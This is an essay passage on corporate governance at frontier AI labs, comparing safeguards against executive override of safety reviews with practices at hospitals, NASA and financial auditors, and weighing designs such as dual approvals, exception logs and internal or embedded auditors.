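The numbers from hospital research transfer least well to AI labs. Michigan's intensive care units inserted central lines every day and could see within three months that infections had fallen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a lab makes only a few release decisions a year, each about a new model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) says that many of the risks are also unprecedented, so developers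 have few past cases to count and often have to rely on forecasts.

A lab therefore can't show statistically that a second signature prevents disasters. But it could count simpler things, such as how many objections its reviewers raised, how many of those leadership accepted, and how many days the testers had.

AI testers also lack the professional standing of a nurse or a drug company's Qualified Person. They have no licence to lose if they approve a dangerous model, and no professional body to cite when they refuse. Many own shares that could rise after a successful launch, whereas a theatre nurse earns the same whether or not the operation starts on time. Secrecy makes it harder for them to ask a friend at another lab for a second opinion. And if a lab postpones a launch, a less careful rival may win the customers, so the chief executive can sincerely argue for going ahead.

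The most important difference between the Michigan hospitals and an AI lab is who wants the exception. In Michigan, doctors wanted it, and hospital executives backed nurses against them. When a lab's chief executive wants it, nobody in management can back staff against the chief executive, so the backing has to come from the board, a regulator or the law.

Other findings should hold in AI labs despite these differences because they depend on incentives rather than on medicine. People who keep a record for their boss tend not to write down what the boss failed to do. Staff who expect a boss to ignore a warning often keep it to themselves, and company shares and confidentiality rules give AI staff more reasons to stay quiet. Executives will probably learn to dismiss reviewers who object to everything, as doctors learned to dismiss computer alerts.

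### What NASA and auditors have learned

NASA's space shuttle programme is a closer match in some ways, because it made a few high-stakes launch decisions a year under pressure to keep to a schedule. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it.

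The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and "all waivers to them". "Waiver" is NASA's term for an exception. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, FlightGlobal).

After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission described a "silent safety" system at NASA, which budget cuts had left short of people, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much stronger system, but found a safety culture "straining to hold together". An AI lab's leadership could also weaken its safety reviewers by cutting their budget, without changing any rules.

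NASA gave technical authority to engineers outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency fixed another foam problem. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

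The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed. The episode shows that this kind of authority can bind a programme manager but not the head of the organisation. Even so, Griffin had to overrule two named people who had put their reasons in writing, and the public knew before the launch. A lab's chief executive can currently reject a safety recommendation with far less scrutiny.

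Structure also can't make up for poor leadership. In a report carried by SpaceRef, reviewers of NASA's return to flight praised the workforce but wrote that "leadership and managerial shortfalls" had made the effort slower and more expensive than necessary.

Financial auditors call their version of the problem "management override of controls". A company's controls may stop a clerk from recording a false sale, but a finance director can order the clerk to do it. Auditing standards require auditors to treat this as a significant risk at every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors must therefore look for signs of override, such as unusual late entries in the accounts, estimates that lean in management's favour, and large transactions with no clear business purpose.

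An auditor at an AI lab could look for similar traces. She might check whether anyone changed a threshold after the test results came in, whether the judgement calls all favoured release, and whether a release labelled a "pilot" had thousands of users. She would not have to accuse anyone, because she would make the same checks every time.

Such an auditor exposed fraud at the American telecoms company WorldCom, but only after it had run for more than a year. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The finance director asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee instead, and the company dismissed him that month. A lab can't undo an attack carried out with its model the way a company can correct its accounts.

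### Seven designs for a lab

| Design | What it blocks or exposes | What it leaves open | Main cost | Use at labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals from separate reporting lines | Bypass; rejection by one person | Removal, squeeze | Deadlock when the two disagree | Anthropic requires two approvals but does not promise separate lines |
| A safety head whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone | Removal | Squeeze, rejection | A poor choice is harder to replace | None publicly known |
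| A time-limited exception log sent to the board | Hidden rejection | Anything nobody logs | A few hours per exception | Anthropic, in part |
| Public notice of each override | Hidden rejection, quiet rule change | Squeeze, removal | Possible leaks; pressure on reviewers to soften advice | Limited promises at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Internal audit | Bypass and squeeze, usually afterwards | Rejection | Specialist staff, some delay | None publicly known |
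| Outside compliance review | Bypass, usually afterwards | Anything the rules allow | Fees, staff time, security risk | Anthropic, about once a year |
| Embedded auditors | Bypass and squeeze as they happen | Rejection, unless the auditors can stop a release | Constant access to secrets | Early schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI |

#### Two approvals

The simplest way for an executive to bypass a safety process is to phone the launch team. A lab could prevent this by configuring its software to block a model's release until two named people approve it, one of whom doesn't report to the chief executive. OpenAI already blocks internal use of its most capable models until they pass a set of behaviour tests, and it could require a second approval at the same point.

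Labs have planned similar controls to prevent theft. A 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) would require several people to authorise access to a model's weights. In its latest policy, Anthropic recommends going further once AI can automate AI research, when labs would probably need controls on how their own people, "up to and including the company's CEO", use models internally. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it even if its rivals do not.

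Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them and no rule on who may dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, requiring the officer's approval may do little to constrain the chief executive in a serious dispute.

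Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The trust has no such veto over ordinary releases. But Anthropic's officer also makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, so the officer may decide whether the trust gets its veto. At OpenAI, leadership can lower the company's safeguards after a rival's release without anyone else's consent.

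A second approval does not help if a partner holds its own copy of the model, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India. Anthropic's officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. That review would be a good time to require the partner to wait for the same two approvals.

#### A protected head of safety

Under European banking law, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. A lab could adopt the same rule by changing its bylaws.

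The protection would have to cover the head of safety's pay, staff and budget as well as her dismissal. Otherwise a chief executive could keep her in the job but leave her with three staff and no computing power. It would also help if her pay didn't depend on the share price.

The obvious risk is that the lab gets stuck with someone timid or obstructive. A single fixed term of, say, four years would limit how long that could last. It would also avoid a problem with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms that the leadership can decline to renew.

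#### An exception log

A useful record of an exception would name the rule, the person who wanted the exception and the person who approved it. It would also include the reasons, the reviewers' objections in their own words and an expiry date. The reviewers should write it, because nurses who filled in checklists for their surgeons recorded far fewer omissions than cameras did.

The expiry date matters because exceptions tend to become normal. In 1985 NASA made a fault in the shuttle's booster rocket seals a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for every flight until the seals failed on Challenger. Each waiver may have looked reasonable to the person who signed it, but a board that saw the sixth in a row might have asked why the constraint still existed.

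Anthropic has something close to this. It promises to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and generally to disclose them in its next risk report, which comes out every three to six months. The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. The risk report and the board update could both arrive after a release, so a log would work better if each entry reached the board within a day.

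Shortening a review may not break any rule, and then there is no exception to log. A lab could fix this by setting a minimum review period, so that any shorter review would need a logged exception.

#### Public notice

Publishing each override would let customers, regulators and staff react, though it would not stop a chief executive from overriding the process. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

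Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, a notice that a lab had released a model despite a weakness in its cyber safeguards would tell attackers where to look. The lab could announce the override immediately and publish the details once it had fixed the weakness.

Executives would also want to avoid having an override to announce, so they might press reviewers to change "do not release" to "release with care". The record would then show no override. Reviewers could protect themselves by filing their written advice with the board before discussing it with the leadership.

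Telling employees is a useful compromise. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, but it narrowed the group as the company grew and the reports became more sensitive. The smaller group of well-informed employees is still a more demanding audience than a chief executive and one officer.

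#### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. Schuett argues that such a team would tell directors how far to trust executives' briefings. The auditors could also sit in on discussions of test results, challenge biased interpretations and take reports from whistleblowers.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models with audits of governance. Model audits are expensive, slow releases directly and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits, which cover release gates and the controls on overrides, are cheap, cause little delay and stay valid for longer. A lab worried about its own leadership should therefore audit its governance first.

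But an annual audit would be too slow, because a lab would make about three major release decisions between audits. The auditors would need to review at least some decisions as the lab made them.

Schuett accepts that this could delay a release by weeks or months if the auditors found serious flaws. He points out that haste can be expensive too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Because this was a commercial embarrassment rather than a catastrophe, executives may mostly learn from it to check their demonstrations.

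Schuett found no sign that any frontier lab had an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues later found little evidence that labs had independent checks on their governance, as opposed to their models. Labs could add internal auditors as they sell shares to the public, because listed companies normally have them. Those auditors mostly look at finances, though, and few people know both auditing and AI.

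#### Outside compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outside firm checks whether a lab followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that these reviews would make labs more careful, partly because people tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management.

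Giving reviewers access to a lab's files raises security concerns. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A lab can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

The review checks only compliance with the framework, not the framework's quality, so a chief executive who rejects advice as the rules allow would pass. Homewood and colleagues also leave open what should happen when a lab fails. Their least demanding version delays nothing, and even their most comprehensive one delays only certain actions until the lab complies in key areas.

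Anthropic now commissions a review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. In its own 2024 review, the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It deserves credit for publishing these lapses. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may have been sensible, but it shows that a lab can respond to a failed check by relaxing the rule.

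#### Embedded auditors

Auditors who work inside a lab could notice a shortened review while there was still time to object. In *Send them in*, Leicht argues that they should watch the company rather than individual models, because the dangerous decision may come long before a release. He wants them in the lab's internal chats and canteen, with the right to talk to executives and a direct line to government. They would have little authority of their own, so someone in government would still have to intervene.

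*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* draws on bank supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams are expensive, but only a handful of American companies work at the AI frontier. The essay acknowledges that supervision has limits, since bank staff can't use private messaging for work but can still talk privately in person. An executive could pressure a reviewer the same way.

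Auditors who spend every day with a lab's staff may also come to share their outlook. Rotating them between labs would help, but some of what they had learned would be lost. Who hires them matters even more. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting a lab pick its own auditor creates a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have its own money at stake, although it might struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic's partial answer is simpler. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, and it can also order a review.

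*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a private auditing industry so that labs are no longer left to evaluate themselves. The audits would also cover how a lab makes safety decisions, which most current evaluators don't examine.

California has begun to build such an industry. In September it passed two laws that set criteria for independent verifiers and create a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both, while a software trade group warned that they could create a separate Californian regime. On 7 December a state legislator introduced the ASSURE Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). If it passes, the chief executives of those companies could no longer choose whether to have outside auditors.

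### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a lab is about to release a dangerous model. Its reviewers spot the danger with probability 0.9. If they spot it, they raise it clearly with probability 0.5, and if they raise it clearly, the chief executive acts on the warning with probability 0.5. The lab stops the release only if all three happen, so the chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%.

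| Change | Calculation | Chance of stopping the release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Perfect tests | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| Reviewers more willing to speak up | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 36% |
| A second, independent person who can stop the release | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 | about 34% |
| A second person who always yields to the same pressure | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 22.5% |
| More speaking up and an independent second person | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 54% |

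The figure of 0.75 assumes that the second person hears the same warning and also heeds half of all warnings. The chance that both ignore it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Making the tests perfect barely helps here, because they were already good and the warning was usually lost afterwards. A lab that spends heavily on evaluations and nothing on what happens to the results may also gain little from better tests.

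The second person helps only as far as she is independent of the chief executive. If she reports to him, owns the same shares and fears the same rival, she will tend to give way when he does. In practice she would probably be partly independent. If she stood firm in only a fifth of the cases where he ignored the warning, the chance of stopping the release would be 27%.

The model treats the steps as separate, which is an important simplification. Reviewers who speak up more often may raise weaker points, and the chief executive may heed a smaller share of their concerns. If that share fell from 0.5 to 0.3, raising the second figure to 0.8 would leave the lab slightly worse off than before, at 21.6%.

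### Vetoes that cause delay

A second person who can stop dangerous releases can also stop safe ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in 20 is dangerous and that reviewers raise a false alarm about a tenth of the safe ones. With one decision-maker, the lab would needlessly delay about one of the 19 safe models. With two independent decision-makers, it would delay about 1.4. For each additional dangerous release it stopped, the lab would therefore needlessly delay about four more safe ones.

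A safety veto is well worth having if it delays a release by three weeks and the release could cause thousands of deaths. It is less attractive if the delay lasts six months, or if defenders urgently need the model, so the veto should expire quickly unless the board renews it. For example, a head of safety might be able to hold a release for ten days while she puts her case to the directors.

A time limit also reduces the danger that someone captures the veto. A head of safety could use a veto with no time limit to win a bigger budget or to impose her own views on a question that has little to do with safety. Executives could capture the veto too. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. If the head of safety never objects, the models may be good, or she may have been appointed because she is friendly to executives. The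 board would need its own source of information to tell which.

### Owners who can rewrite the rules

The most serious objection is that whoever controls a company can change its own rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In the February 2026 rewrite, it removed its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that promise to the first version.

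A promise gives little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep, because that is when the protection matters. Anthropic did have a serious argument, which was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Not every revision loosened the policy, either. The April 2026 version strengthened the trust's control over outside reviews.

Notice periods would help. A lab could let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones by 60 days. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

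Even a notice period works only while the board is willing to enforce it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could replace the directors and then change the rule. Against an owner like that, internal designs can delay an override and leave witnesses and a written record, which make it more embarrassing and easier to investigate. To stop him, the rule would have to come from someone he can't outvote, as with the legal requirement that a Qualified Person sign off a batch before a drug company can sell it.
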